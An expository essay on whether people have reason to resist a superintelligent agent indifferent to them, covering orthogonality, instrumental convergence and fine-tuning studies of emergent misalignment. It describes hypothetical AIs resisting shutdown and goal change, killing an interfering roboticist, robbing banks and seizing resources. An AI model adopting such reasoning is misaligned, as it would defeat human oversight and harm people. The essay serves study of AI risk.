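# Whether humans have reason to resist a powerful agent that is morally indifferent toward them

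## The question and its terms

An agent is morally indifferent toward people when it gives their welfare and rights no intrinsic weight in its choices. Political philosophers have long asked what people should do about a stronger party of that kind, such as a tyrant or a conquering state. The question has come up again in the debate about superintelligence, meaning a mind far better than any human at nearly every intellectual task. Some writers think such a mind might have goals unrelated to humans and be too powerful for them to stop.

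Thompson (2026), in *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, gives a simple version of the problem. An agent far more capable than people wants only to make as many paperclips as it can. It needs zinc to make them, and human communities own the zinc. The agent can either steal the zinc or buy it at the market price in exchange for money, effort or computing power. It gives the owners' welfare no weight in that decision. Suppose the owners are a few mining towns that live off the zinc. The agent wants the zinc because it is useful for making paperclips, and it neither bears the towns a grudge nor is mistaken about the facts.

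The paperclip example goes back at least to the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2003), who used it in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* to illustrate a completely arbitrary goal. He thought an agent with that goal might resist any attempt to change it. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) added the examples of counting the grains of sand on the island of Boracay and calculating decimals of pi forever. Such silly goals are useful because hardly anyone attributes human pride and resentment to a machine that counts sand, as readers do without noticing when they picture a conqueror.

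Paperclips are this agent's final goal, meaning it wants them for their own sake. Zinc is an instrumental goal, which the agent wants only because it serves the final one. The difference matters to the towns because, as Bostrom notes, an intelligent agent will routinely change its instrumental goals as it learns more. If this one found a cheaper coating for its wire, it would still want paperclips, but it might suddenly lose interest in the towns, ending both the threat of theft and any prospect of a sale.

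"Far more capable" also needs defining. In 2003 Bostrom defined a superintelligence as an intellect far superior to even the most gifted humans at almost everything, and his list of examples included wisdom and social skill as well as creative work in science. The chess computer Deep Blue doesn't qualify because it was good at only one thing. Corporations and the scientific community can do things no single person can, but they don't qualify either, because they aren't integrated enough to count as one intellect. If wisdom includes goodness, Bostrom's definition makes a superintelligence good by definition, when whether it would be good should be an open question. In a later paper, Bostrom avoids this problem by using "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and fitting means to ends. He uses this narrower sense in his orthogonality thesis, which holds that more or less any level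 of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal.

### Caring, indifferent and hostile agents

The paperclip maker is an indifferent agent. A caring agent gives people's welfare or rights some weight for their own sake, and a hostile agent counts harm to others, or the defeat of what is good, as a gain in itself. *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, Yudkowsky's early study of how to design a benevolent machine, sorted conduct into pairs: benevolent or malevolent, safe or uncaring, helpful or hostile. Pairs like these make it easy to confuse an agent that does not care about us with one that is against us.

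A little notation shows the difference. Let *C* be the number of paperclips and *H* be how well people fare, and suppose an agent ranks outcomes by the sum *C* + *wH*. The agent cares about people if *w* is positive, is indifferent to them if *w* is zero, and is hostile to them if *w* is negative, in which case it will give up some paperclips to make people worse off. The sum is crude because it has no obvious place for rights, which many people think of as limits on what anyone may do to raise a total. But it does show that caring comes in degrees. An agent with a very small positive *w* cares about the towns but may still take their zinc if the gain in paperclips is large enough.

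The difference between indifferent, hostile and caring agents is easiest to see when the agent has nothing to gain. Suppose the agent has all the zinc it can use, and wrecking a town's mine would take a little effort. An indifferent agent leaves the mine alone, but a hostile one may wreck it anyway. Now suppose a shaft collapses and the agent could dig the miners out and make only slightly fewer paperclips as a result. A caring agent has a motive to dig, while an indifferent agent has none unless it expects to use the miners later, in which case it values them for their usefulness, roughly as it values its drills.

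Writers on AI risk mostly worry about indifference. *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues, 2010) has a section headed "Indifference, Not Malice", which treats the rebellion of resentful robots as science fiction. The economist Bryan Caplan (2016), replying to Yudkowsky on a blog, reproduces his claim that a paperclip maximizer need not hate people to hurt them. Some work does address hostility. *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful* (Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton) defines spite as a terminal, or final, preference for frustrating other agents' preferences, "at least under some conditions". The qualification is sensible, because an agent might be spiteful only toward those who have crossed it and indifferent to everyone else. Spite in this sense is a little narrower than hostility as defined above, because an agent that wanted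 the good to fail, as such, would be hostile even if it took no interest in what any particular person preferred.

An agent can be indifferent toward people and still care about something else, even something admirable. An agent that is devoted to preserving coral reefs but gives no thought to the people who live beside them is indifferent toward those people.

### Three questions

Three questions are easy to confuse: whether the towns have reason for concern, whether they have reason to resist, and whether the agent has reason to hold back.

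All of them concern normative reasons, which are facts that count in favour of a response. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016) distinguishes these from motivating reasons, the considerations that move someone to act. In its example, a tax on sugary drinks would reduce child obesity, which is a normative reason for a finance minister to introduce it, but a corrupt minister might introduce it because her husband sells low-sugar drinks. So showing that the agent has reason to leave the zinc alone does not show that it will, and even if it does, its motive may be unrelated to that reason.

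Having reason to be concerned differs from having reason to resist, because one fact can favour a feeling and an action to different degrees. The same entry gives the example of a coming election, which may be a reason both to register to vote and to fear that things will get worse. The towns have reason to worry because the agent needs zinc and gives them no weight. Whether they should also fight depends on further facts, such as what they would lose by fighting and whether it could work. A reason to fight can be real and still be outweighed. If the towns would certainly be beaten, and would lose their homes as well as their metal, they may have every reason to worry but, on balance, no good reason to fight.

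What someone ought to do can also depend on whether we consider all the facts or only what that person knows. The philosopher Judith Thomson imagined someone who comes home and flips a light switch, which by a freak coincidence will badly burn a neighbour. Given all the facts, the person ought not to flip it, though flipping it seems fine given what they know. The towns are in a similar position if the agent has privately settled on paying for every ounce, except that the fact they don't know is a favourable one. A fence round the mine is then a waste of money given all the facts, but it may be just what the towns ought to build given what they know. Disputes about concern often depend on which of these standards someone has in mind, and people dealing with an unfamiliar mind can only act on what they know.

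### Why a reason for the towns need not be a reason for the agent

Reasons also differ in their source. A prudential reason comes from one's own interests. The towns have a prudential reason to guard their zinc because they will be poor without it. A moral reason comes from what one owes to others, or from what is good or right. The towns' ownership of the zinc is a moral reason not to steal it. For the agent, "own interests" has to mean whatever serves its final goal, since a maker of paperclips might have no comfort or happiness to look after.

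Prudential reasons are the textbook example of what Derek Parfit called agent-relative reasons. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action*, in its entry on that term, traces the idea to Thomas Nagel, who looked at the general principle behind a reason and asked whether the principle refers back to the person who has it. Here is a principle that does:

*If an act would serve p's own interests, then p has reason to do it.*

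When *p* stands for the towns, the principle gives them a reason to guard the zinc, and when it stands for the agent, the principle gives the agent a reason to obtain the zinc and perhaps to get past the guards. Neither side has reasoned badly. They apply the same principle, but their aims conflict, and the towns cannot talk the agent out of its conclusion by pointing to theirs.

Compare a principle that mentions *p* only as the one who acts:

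*If an act would make someone happy, then p has reason to do it.*

Reasons of this second sort are agent-neutral. If the principle is true, the miners' happiness is a reason for anyone who can affect it, including the agent. The agent then has at least some reason to hold back, regardless of what it wants. The encyclopedia links this contrast to what the Victorian moral philosopher Henry Sidgwick called a dualism of practical reason, between self-interest and general benevolence.

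Some moral reasons don't seem to be agent-neutral. If I promised to do something, or if it would help my children, then I in particular have a reason to do it. A town councillor who has promised to protect the mine has a moral reason to do so that a stranger lacks. So even where everyone involved takes morality seriously, a moral reason for one party need not be a reason for another.

Philosophers disagree about whether moral reasons apply to an agent that doesn't care about morality, and their disagreement bears directly on the third question. On a desire-based account, a fact is a reason for someone only if it helps explain how an act would get them something they want. If Ronnie likes to dance, the fact that there will be dancing at a party is a reason for him to go. The misery of the towns, however, is no reason for the paperclip maker to do anything unless it slows production. On a value-based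 account, a reason is a fact that explains how an act would achieve something good, so the misery of the towns may be a reason for the agent even if nothing could bring it to act on that reason. Defenders of the two accounts could still agree on every prediction about what the agent will do with the zinc. Bostrom makes the related point that whether an agent's behaviour is prudentially rational or morally justifiable can matter, but a system whose behaviour is neither may still be very powerful.

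So the answers can combine in several ways. The towns might have reason to worry and to resist while the agent has no reason to hold back. The agent might have a moral or prudential reason to hold back but ignore it or have stronger reasons not to, and then the towns would be no safer. Or the agent might have an excellent prudential reason to buy and act on it, and the towns would still have some cause for concern, because the arrangement depends on the agent's calculations staying the same.

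### What "reason to resist" can mean

Resistance covers any act meant to prevent, limit or end an agent's power over people. In the mildest cases, the towns stop digging or refuse to sell. In stronger cases, they pass laws against the agent, cut its electricity or rewrite its goal, and in the most extreme case they destroy it. Refusing to build such an agent also counts. These acts need very different amounts of justification, so an argument for one doesn't automatically justify a stronger one.

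"Reason" is just as ambiguous in this phrase. Sometimes a person who claims the towns have reason to resist means only that resisting makes sense given what the towns want. Bostrom gives the example of the Luddites, handloom weavers who expected mechanized looms to make their skills worthless. He says they may have had good instrumental reasons to oppose the looms, even though the looms made textile production more efficient. One can accept that without deciding whether the mill owners did anything wrong, or whether the weavers had a right to break a loom.

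Sometimes the claim is that the towns are permitted to resist and would wrong nobody by doing so. Being permitted to do something isn't a reason to do it, just as being permitted to paint my door green gives me no reason to paint it. But permission does remove an objection, and when the act is sabotage or killing, people are usually arguing about that objection. Sometimes the claim is instead that someone has a duty to resist and would do wrong by giving in, perhaps because others depend on them.

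Any of these can hold without the others. The towns may be permitted to cut the agent's power line, but doing so would be foolish if the same line powers their hospital. Steering the agent toward a weaker neighbour's zinc deposit to save their own might be prudent but is hardly permissible. A guard who has sworn to protect the miners may have a duty to stay at the gate even when every prudential reason favours running. An argument that resistance would fail therefore counts heavily against the prudence of resisting, less against a duty to resist, and perhaps not at all against a permission to resist, though some philosophers would say that pointless violence is never permissible.

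Two hopes weigh against all this. The first is that a highly intelligent agent would also be morally good. Bostrom wrote in 2003 that if moral questions have right answers that reasoning and evidence can reach, a superintelligence could find those answers more accurately than people can. The second is that a selfish agent would benefit from behaving decently. Thompson argues this for an acquisitive superintelligence, and the argument is close to the idea behind contractarianism, the view that moral rules bind because each party gains when everyone follows them.

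## Whether a very intelligent agent could be indifferent or opposed to morality

The orthogonality thesis denies that great intelligence always brings good values. If it did, people would have less to fear from a powerful agent the more intelligent it was. Bostrom writes, "Intelligence and final goals are orthogonal axes along which possible agents can freely vary." This means that an agent could combine almost any level of intelligence with almost any final goal.

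The thesis is easier to believe than it first sounds, because "intelligence" here means only skill at finding ways to achieve a goal. That skill can serve any goal, whether curing malaria or counting grains of sand. The word "almost" allows for a few exceptions. A very unintelligent system might be unable to hold a complicated goal, and a highly intelligent one that urgently wanted to be stupid might soon make itself so. The thesis is about what is possible, and doesn't address how likely a superintelligence is to have bad goals or how hard it would be to give it good ones.

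The eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume thought that beliefs alone never move anyone to act, because action also needs a desire. If he was right, an agent could learn every moral truth without being moved to act on any of them. Bostrom welcomes this support but argues that his thesis doesn't depend on it. Even if some beliefs do motivate by themselves, an agent with strong enough desires could override them, or a highly intelligent agent might never form them. He also considers Parfit's imaginary man who cares about his future pains except those that fall on a Tuesday, and who would therefore choose agony next Tuesday over a mild ache on Wednesday. Parfit calls this preference irrational. Bostrom replies that the man could still be superb at planning, which is all his thesis requires.

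The more narrowly we define intelligence, the easier the thesis is to defend, but the less obvious it is that a mind able to overpower humanity would be intelligent only in that sense.

### Two senses of "intelligence"

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, build their objection on this gap. They reconstruct the usual argument that AI could cause human extinction as follows:

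1. Superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control.
2. Any level of intelligence can go with any goals.
3. Therefore, superintelligent AI poses an existential risk to humanity.

"Existential Risk from AI and Orthogonality: Can We Have It Both Ways?" (Müller and Cannon, 2021) accepts both premises of the standard argument that AI is an existential risk, but only if "intelligence" has a different meaning in each. The premise that humans could lose control of a superintelligent AI concerns general intelligence, the kind humans have, at a higher level. The premise that any level of intelligence can go with any goal concerns instrumental intelligence, which finds ways to reach a given goal and never questions it. If the word has two meanings, the conclusion doesn't follow.

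Müller and Cannon illustrate general intelligence with an adult playing chess with a small child. The adult can step back from the board, decide that the point of the game is for both to enjoy it, and let the child win. In the usual stories about dangerous AI, a chess computer also steps back, and works out that it needs electricity to keep winning or that it could weaken its opponents. Müller and Cannon ask why a machine that can see all this would not also ask whether winning matters. They imagine a vastly improved version of AlphaGo, the program that plays the board game Go. They find it arbitrary to suppose, as the usual stories do, that it could work out that killing all humans would improve its chances, but not that some things are more important than winning at Go.

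They see four ways to defend it. Intelligent agents might be unable to reflect on their goals, might be able to but not do so, might reflect but never revise their goals, or might revise them but not act on the revision. All four, they say, conflict with the fact that humans sometimes reflect on their goals, revise them and act accordingly.

Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, responds to each option. He rejects the idea that a superintelligence would be unable to reflect, since by definition it can do any thinking that humans can. He also rejects the idea that it would revise its goals without acting on the new ones, because an AI's goal is whatever it acts to achieve. He leaves open whether it would bother to reflect on its final goals, and suspects that the answer depends on its design.

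The remaining option is that it would reflect on its goal but not revise it, and here Häggström mostly agrees. Suppose something prompts the paperclip maker to ask whether preserving ecosystems would be a better goal. It hasn't changed its goal yet, so it would still judge "better" by the number of paperclips. Switching to ecosystems would almost always mean fewer paperclips, so it would keep its goal. Häggström imagines one exception, in which a stronger AI captures the paperclip maker and offers to maintain a heap of 10<sup>17</sup> paperclips if it takes up ecosystem preservation, and to destroy every paperclip it finds if it refuses. The paperclip maker would then change its goal in order to have more paperclips.

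In the Go player example, he points out that being able to consider a claim differs from being able to accept it. More intelligence makes it harder to believe that the moon is made of green cheese, because the claim is false. The Go player can consider whether killing all humans has "negative utility". If that phrase means fewer wins at Go, the claim is false and a clever machine will reject it. If it means more violations of the Ten Commandments, the machine can accept the claim and still not care.

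This seems to answer the charge that the argument relies on two meanings of "intelligence". Skill at reaching goals in a wide range of situations is enough to make a machine hard to control, so the narrow sense can serve in both premises. But Häggström admits that one of his replies is somewhat circular. When the biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked him why the machine couldn't move beyond paperclips and see that ecosystems are worth more, he answered that a machine that did so would never have had paperclips as its final goal. This assumes that a very intelligent agent can have a fixed final goal like making paperclips, which is what his critics doubt. His reply fails if some goals are objectively better and any sufficiently intelligent agent would discover this and act on it.

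Häggström credits Stuart Armstrong with the idea that goals might drift over time toward certain stable ones. If the orthogonality thesis is right, nearly any goal can be stable, and if moral truth compels every intelligent agent, there may be only one stable goal. Between these two positions, there might be a handful of stable goals, some much better for people than others.

### Whether learning about the world teaches decency

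Even if the orthogonality thesis is true, bad superintelligences could still be very unlikely. Railton (2020), in *Ethical Learning, Natural and Artificial*, suggests a "root connection" between learning to respond to evidence and learning to respond to what matters ethically. If so, it would be hard to remove the ethical part of a general intelligence without damaging the rest.

Railton bases part of his case on how infants learn. A baby cannot predict much of its world without predicting the people in it, so it has to learn what they want and believe, and to represent their states of mind as distinct from its own. By the age of three or four, children question adults' rules if they think the rules are unfair or cause needless harm. Railton thinks a machine could learn something similar without feeling anything, provided it models people's goals and gives those goals some weight of their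 own in its decisions.

Railton also cites research that finds serious deficits in psychopaths, whom films often portray as masters of cold calculation. They have trouble with attention, impulse control, and foreseeing bad outcomes, even for themselves. Machiavellian people are a harder case because they can be clever and do well for a long time. Railton replies that they exploit communities of knowledge that other people maintain, and that building such a community takes more than the ability to exploit one.

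Dung (2024), in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, replies that moral understanding does not entail moral motivation. A superintelligence might answer moral questions better than anyone alive without caring about morality. If all it ultimately wants is paperclips, it has no motive to start wanting something else. In a shorter summary of his argument, Dung compares it to a footballer who wants his team to win. The footballer has a reason to keep that wish, because changing it might lead him to join the other side.

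This doesn't fully answer Railton, who defines ethical sensitivity as a capacity to respond appropriately to what matters as well as to detect it. If learning about people instils that response along with the knowledge, it also instils the motive. But evidence from humans can't show that learning must do this. A confidence trickster may read his victim's distress accurately and use it against her. A single disorder might also damage both attention and sympathy in a human brain even if neither depends on the other. Dung cites the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's observation that very few great scientists of the twentieth century supported the Nazis, with Werner Heisenberg perhaps the most striking exception. The same doubt applies here, because those scientists had human sympathies before they learned any physics.

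Still, people seem to change their final goals after reflection, so a superintelligence might too. Dung gives two replies. First, if a person's final goals are basic drives, such as those for food and oxygen, then people don't revise them either. Second, the process that gives an AI its goals may have nothing to do with its reasoning, even if human goals and reasoning are linked.

Petersen (2016), in *Superintelligence as superethical*, makes a bolder argument using assumptions that he thinks Bostrom shares. He starts by pointing out that the word "paperclip" is vague. It is unclear whether it covers staples, clips 20 nanometres long, or clips so flimsy that they would snap in use. A designer cannot settle every such question in advance, so the machine has to learn what its goal is. But learning requires a standard of success, and any standard by which the machine corrected its final goal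 would seem to be its real final goal. Petersen proposes that the machine instead adjusts its goals and beliefs until they cohere, much as a person who vaguely wants to be happy gradually works out what that involves.

Petersen then argues that coherence leads to ethics. A coherent agent has to treat its later selves as partners. The philosopher Sharon Street imagined a woman, Hortense, who doesn't care about future Tuesdays and books a painful Tuesday operation to save a little on the anaesthetic. Hortense knows that when Tuesday comes she will be horrified and cancel, so she may have to hire thugs to drag her there. For software that can copy itself, Petersen sees no sharp line between a later self and a descendant. He also sees none between the machine and the designers whose purposes it carries on, or between those designers and other people. He concludes that a machine trying to make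 its goals cohere would take everyone's goals into account, and he thinks that doing this is the same thing as ethical reasoning. On his view, a machine built to make paperclips would end up making useful ones, which requires leaving some people alive to use them.

Petersen gives only about a 30% chance that superintelligences will automatically be ethical. He admits that his argument doesn't apply to a machine with a simple goal that needs no learning, such as making as many objects as possible from one exact alloy in one exact shape. The step from the machine's goals to everyone else's also looks weak. The two could still be distinct without a sharp line between them, just as people can tell a hill from the plain around it. And a machine that studies its designers to find out what they meant by "paperclip" would learn what they want but might not come to want it too.

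A machine might also acquire a complicated goal without reasoning about it. In reinforcement learning, a common training method, designers choose a function that scores the system's behaviour, and training improves the system's score. Dung notes that video-game systems trained this way have found exploits such as moving endlessly in circles to collect points, so they combine great skill with a silly goal. But he leaves open whether training on just any scoring function could produce the much wider abilities of a superintelligence. If it couldn't, a superintelligence's abilities would put some limit on its goals.

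### The argument from moral truth

Dung also considers an argument that he attributes to earlier work by Häggström. It tries to close the gap between knowing and caring:

1. There are objective moral truths. (This is moral realism.)
2. These truths are knowable, so a superintelligence would know them.
3. Necessarily, anyone who sincerely judges that they morally ought to do something has a motive to do it. (This is a strong form of moral internalism.)
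4. Therefore, a superintelligence would have a motive to do what it morally ought to do.

None of the premises is eccentric. In the 2020 PhilPapers survey of professional philosophers, as Dung reports it, 65.35% of metaethicists (specialists in the nature of morality) accepted or leaned toward moral realism, and 25.88% toward anti-realism. They were more evenly split on internalism, with 41.18% for it and 44.80% for externalism, the view that someone can sincerely judge an act to be right and have no motive to do it. The argument needs both realism and internalism. If the same people answered both questions, between about 7% and 41% of them hold or lean toward both. Dung thinks being a realist makes someone more likely to be an externalist, so the true figure is probably not near the top of that range.

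Many internalists hold weaker views. Some say that moral judgment motivates people if they are psychologically normal or practically rational. A superintelligence might be neither. Others say that other motives can outweigh the moral one. In that case, the paperclip maker would resemble an agent that gives people's welfare a very small positive weight, and it might still take the zinc.

The traditional test case for the strong view is the amoralist, such as a professor of moral philosophy who explains clearly why stealing from the poor is wrong, gives her students sound advice about their own lives, and feels nothing when she takes money from a charity box. An externalist says she knows that she is doing wrong and doesn't care. If that description is right, premise 3 is false.

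A strong internalist can't accept that description, but needs some other way to explain the professor, since people like her seem possible. The usual answer is that she isn't really making moral judgments. Perhaps she uses "wrong" in inverted commas, to mean what other people call wrong, or perhaps she has never fully mastered the word. Dung points out that neither answer makes her any less intelligent. She is disqualified because her judgments don't move her. Strong internalism is therefore compatible with a superintelligence announcing that killing is wrong and then turning everyone into paperclips. It implies only that the announcement was not a sincere moral judgment.

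A defender of the argument might answer that such a machine would lack some moral knowledge, which premise 2 rules out. But if moral knowledge requires being moved, premise 2 already assumes that a superintelligence would be moved, which doesn't follow from its intelligence. If moral knowledge requires only getting the answers right, the professor has it too. Bostrom similarly allows that an agent could be an impeccable planner and still lack some faculty needed to understand moral facts fully. This reply seems better than denying moral truth, because it works even if the realist is right about everything else.

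The argument might also prove less than its supporters hope. *What might superintelligences value?*, an essay published by Oxford University Press, contrasts Hume with Immanuel Kant, whose followers, it says, expect the desires of rational beings to converge. It suggests that all rational agents want knowledge, and that superintelligences seeking it might discover a cosmic purpose that changes what they want. But nothing guarantees that humans matter to that purpose.

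### Whether an agent could want what is bad

An indifferent agent pays no attention to the good. According to an old argument, no agent can really go further and oppose it. The argument rests on the "guise of the good" thesis, that people want things only because those things seem good to them in some way. A thief wants the comfort that money brings, and a bully enjoys feeling powerful. In *Intention* (1957), the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe imagined a man who says he wants a saucer of mud. If we ask what for, and he answers that he wants it for nothing and that nothing about it is attractive, we no longer understand what he means by wanting it.

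Satan in John Milton's *Paradise Lost* says "Evil, be thou my good", which looks like a counterexample to the view that agents pursue only what they see as good. Anscombe thought we can still understand him, because we can ask what is good about evil and get an answer. The answer is that he keeps his will free by refusing to submit.

David Velleman, in *The Guise of the Good* (1992), objected that Anscombe's reading makes Satan too tame, because he still pursues the good and is only mistaken about where to find it. Velleman thinks the thesis confuses wanting something with approving of it. On his view, to want something is to treat it as a thing to be brought about, so it has to seem attainable, but it doesn't have to seem good. Someone in despair may want to smash things because they are worth keeping.

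Velleman's objection is persuasive about people in such moods, but the outcome of this debate matters little to the towns. Even if the thesis is true, it requires only that a hostile agent see something good in what it does, and the pleasure of revenge would be enough. Petersen mentions the philosopher Allan Gibbard's example of a perfectly coherent Caligula who seeks to maximize suffering. This Caligula may think suffering is splendid, but that doesn't help his victims. The example also counts against the hope that coherence by itself makes an agent ethical.

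In *Religion within the Boundaries of Mere Reason* (1793), Kant argued that human beings can't have a devilish will. A devilish being's reason would be entirely free of the moral law's pull, and opposition to the law would itself be a motive for it. In his view, bad people put self-love above the law and obey it only when it suits them, but they don't reject the law as such or make defiance of it their motive. He thought no human being could shake off the law's hold, so even the worst person feels some pull toward doing right.

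His denial is about humans, and it is unclear how far it applies to machines. Kant thought that the moral law binds all rational beings, so he might have said that a machine capable of reasoning about what to do would also feel the pull of morality. But a machine could plan brilliantly without being rational in his demanding sense. An agent needs even less to share Caligula's goal, because it can aim at suffering without any idea of right and wrong. Satan does need that idea, since he has to know what is good in order to oppose it. If strong internalism is true, he must also feel some attraction to the good when he sincerely judges what he ought to do. That attraction would conflict with his aim, but it might not make him any less dangerous.

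### What fine-tuning does to a model's values

Experiments on language models offer some evidence, though none of it comes from a superintelligence. Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o, training it further on a small dataset of 6,000 requests for help with Python code, paired with answers that contained security holes. Afterward the model gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, an effect they called emergent misalignment.

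Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, reproduced the effect at OpenAI and found that it didn't require training on bad code. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on wrong advice in eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance, and asked the resulting models 44 test questions. They counted an answer as misaligned only if it showed malicious intent to harm or control people, or promoted illegal or unethical acts. Training on wrong advice in any of the fields led to misaligned answers to unrelated questions, while training on correct advice did not. When they asked the model trained on bad car advice for ten ways to make money quickly, its list began with robbing a bank, running a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting.

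They also looked for the cause inside the model, using a tool that breaks its internal activity into about 2.1 million features, and found ten that strongly controlled the effect. The most powerful was one they called a "toxic persona". Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o give misaligned answers, and weakening it suppressed such answers in the fine-tuned models. Training on about 200 harmless examples was enough to remove the misalignment that insecure code had caused.

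These results seem to support the orthogonality thesis. A few thousand examples turned a mostly decent model into one that recommends bank robbery, and a few hundred turned it back, apparently without changing its intelligence much. The effect on ability is uncertain, though. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) warn in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* that the usual tests can confuse misalignment with a loss of ability. They tracked eight kinds of bad behaviour across 8 models and 13 datasets, and found that models with similar overall scores could behave badly in very different ways.

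But the results can also suggest that values are connected, as Railton and Petersen might expect. After learning to give bad advice about cars, the model showed other vices that nobody had trained into it, such as recommending bank robbery. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, raised misalignment to as much as 62% in previously well-behaved models by strengthening single features. When they searched a million web documents for the origins of such features, they found recurring stories about villains and domination. Perhaps the models learned from human writing that a character who does one bad thing will do others.

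Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, dispute this picture of a hidden villain. They measured how far each of 822 test prompts lay from the fine-tuning data in the original model's internal representation. The farther a prompt was from that data, the less evil the fine-tuned model's answer tended to be, with an average correlation of −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset. The original models showed almost no such pattern. Form mattered as well as content, since rewriting the same material as code instead of advice cut misalignment by 52.5% on average. They also found no single direction inside the models that represented misalignment in general. The directions produced by bad medical and bad financial advice were very similar, but the one produced by insecure code had almost nothing in common with the medical one. When they removed the insecure-code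 direction from a model trained on bad medical advice, the model's behaviour got worse.

These findings weaken the claim that values are linked, but don't refute it. Bad conduct does spread beyond the training examples, but mostly to prompts that resemble them. That is less than one would expect if the model had taken on a whole new character. The quick cure may also be less impressive. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that models in its experiments also seemed to recover almost at once, but largely because the answers in the training data differed in length.

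Even if a model's values fit together, the experiments give no reason to expect them to be good. The same training method that makes a model consistently helpful can make it behave badly across a wide range of questions. These models were also closer to hostile than indifferent, at least in what they wrote.

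## How an agent without ill will comes to harm people

An agent doesn't have to wish people ill to harm them. For the paperclip maker and the mining towns, the usual argument runs like this:

1. The agent wants as many paperclips as possible, and this goal doesn't mention people.
2. With more metal, energy, computing power and time, it could make more paperclips.
3. People own some of these things, live on top of others, and use up others by heating their homes and growing food.
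4. People might also interfere by switching the agent off, changing its goal or building a rival.
5. Nothing in the goal counts against harming people. If removing them would lead to more paperclips than any other option, the agent will remove them.

Much of the dispute is about whether the condition in the last step holds, because the agent could instead buy the metal, dig somewhere else or ignore people.

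### Means that serve almost any goal

The argument relies on instrumental convergence, the claim that agents with very different final goals would seek many of the same means. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2007) argued in *The Basic AI Drives* that advanced AI systems of any design would develop certain "drives", tendencies that a system will have unless something counteracts them. A goal-seeking system would try to understand and improve itself. It would make its goals precise by expressing them as a utility function, which scores outcomes by how desirable they are. It would then protect that function from change and its measure of success from corruption. It would also protect itself from damage, acquire resources and use them efficiently.

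*Rational agents have universal drives* (Omohundro, 2013) illustrates these drives with a robot whose only goal is to win as many chess games as possible against good players. It can't win games while unplugged, so it has reason to stop people from unplugging it. If it expects a particular roboticist to keep trying, it has reason to kill him, and murder wouldn't lower its score. It also has reason to rob banks, because money would buy chess books and tutors. *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009) compares the robot's behavior to that of a human sociopath obsessed with chess.

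Bostrom thinks the word "drive" is misleading because it suggests an urge that willpower might overcome. Hardly anyone has a drive to fill out tax returns, but most people have a good instrumental reason to do it. He lists five instrumental goals that would help with a wide range of final goals, and he allows exceptions to each of them:

| Instrumental goal | Why it usually helps | When it may not |
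|---|---|---|
| Survival | An agent that still exists can keep working toward its goal | A copy with the same goal could do the work instead |
| Keeping its final goal | An agent is more likely to achieve a goal that it still has | Others would trust it more, and offer it better deals, if it had a different goal |
| Greater intelligence | Better reasoning leads to better decisions | It can get reliable advice, or learning costs more than it brings in |
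| Better technology | The agent gets more out of the same materials and energy | Developing the technology costs more than it returns |
| Resources | Almost any project can use more matter and energy | Rivals have already claimed everything within reach |

Giving the agent a modest goal may not prevent harm. Bostrom imagines one that wants to make just 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it could use more resources to check that there are 32, and then to check again. Each check is worth less than the last, but the agent will keep checking if it has nothing better to do and loses nothing it cares about by doing so.

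Omohundro credits Carl Shulman with identifying an exception to goal preservation. An agent might benefit from giving itself a desire to retaliate against anyone who harms it, even when retaliating leaves it worse off, and letting others see this desire, because its threats would then be believable. So an agent that starts out indifferent could have a reason to make itself hostile toward its attackers.

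### A model of an agent that takes resources

Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016), in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, turn this argument into mathematics. They divide the universe into regions and give the agent a score for the final state of each one. The agent maximizes the total:

*U* = *U*<sub>1</sub> + *U*<sub>2</sub> + … + *U*<sub>*n*</sub>

An agent is indifferent to a region if nothing that happens there changes its score. But it may still act there, because resources from one region let it do more in the others.

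Suppose the agent is indifferent to a region where people live, and some plan for extracting resources there would replace whatever it used up and leave a surplus that let the agent do better elsewhere than it could without it. Benson-Tilsen and Soares prove that every optimal strategy then takes resources from the region. If a strategy left the region alone, the agent could add the extraction plan to it. The agent would lose nothing in the region, since it doesn't care what happens there, and would gain something elsewhere, so the original strategy wasn't optimal.

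A little concern for the region may not change this. If the region's state can change the agent's score by at most Δ, the result still holds whenever the improvement elsewhere is larger than Δ.

They also give a toy example in which each region is a row of bits, each 0 or 1. The agent can burn a bit to get a unit of energy, then use that unit to flip a bit elsewhere. It wants as many 1s as possible in the regions it cares about. If those regions start with enough 0s to flip, and the people's region isn't one of them, every optimal strategy burns all or all but one of the bits in the people's region. If the agent does care about the people's region, it still turns bits there into 1s and burns the rest. The residents may have liked their bits as they were, and an agent that cares about the state of their region doesn't necessarily care what they want.

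The agent in this model plans perfectly and knows how its world works. Benson-Tilsen and Soares admit that the model therefore can't show when a real system, with limited knowledge and computing power, would begin to behave this way. Their result is also about taking resources, which doesn't have to involve violence. The agent will trade with people as long as trade gains it more than force would, so whether it harms them depends on how much it would use up or lose by doing so.

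### Why costs restrain an indifferent agent more easily than a hostile one

A made-up example shows how cost matters. Suppose an agent is deciding whether to seize a town's mine, and does so only if

gain − cost + *w* × (−harm) > 0

Here "gain" is what the mine is worth to the agent, "cost" is what seizing it would take, "harm" is what the townspeople would lose, and *w* is again the weight the agent gives human welfare. Let the cost be 5 and the harm be 10.

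| Agent | *w* | Gain | Total | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indifferent | 0 | 3 | 3 − 5 = −2 | Holds back |
| Hostile | −0.3 | 3 | 3 − 5 + 3 = +1 | Attacks |
| Indifferent | 0 | 7 | 7 − 5 = +2 | Takes the mine |
| Slightly caring | 0.3 | 7 | 7 − 5 − 3 = −1 | Refrains |

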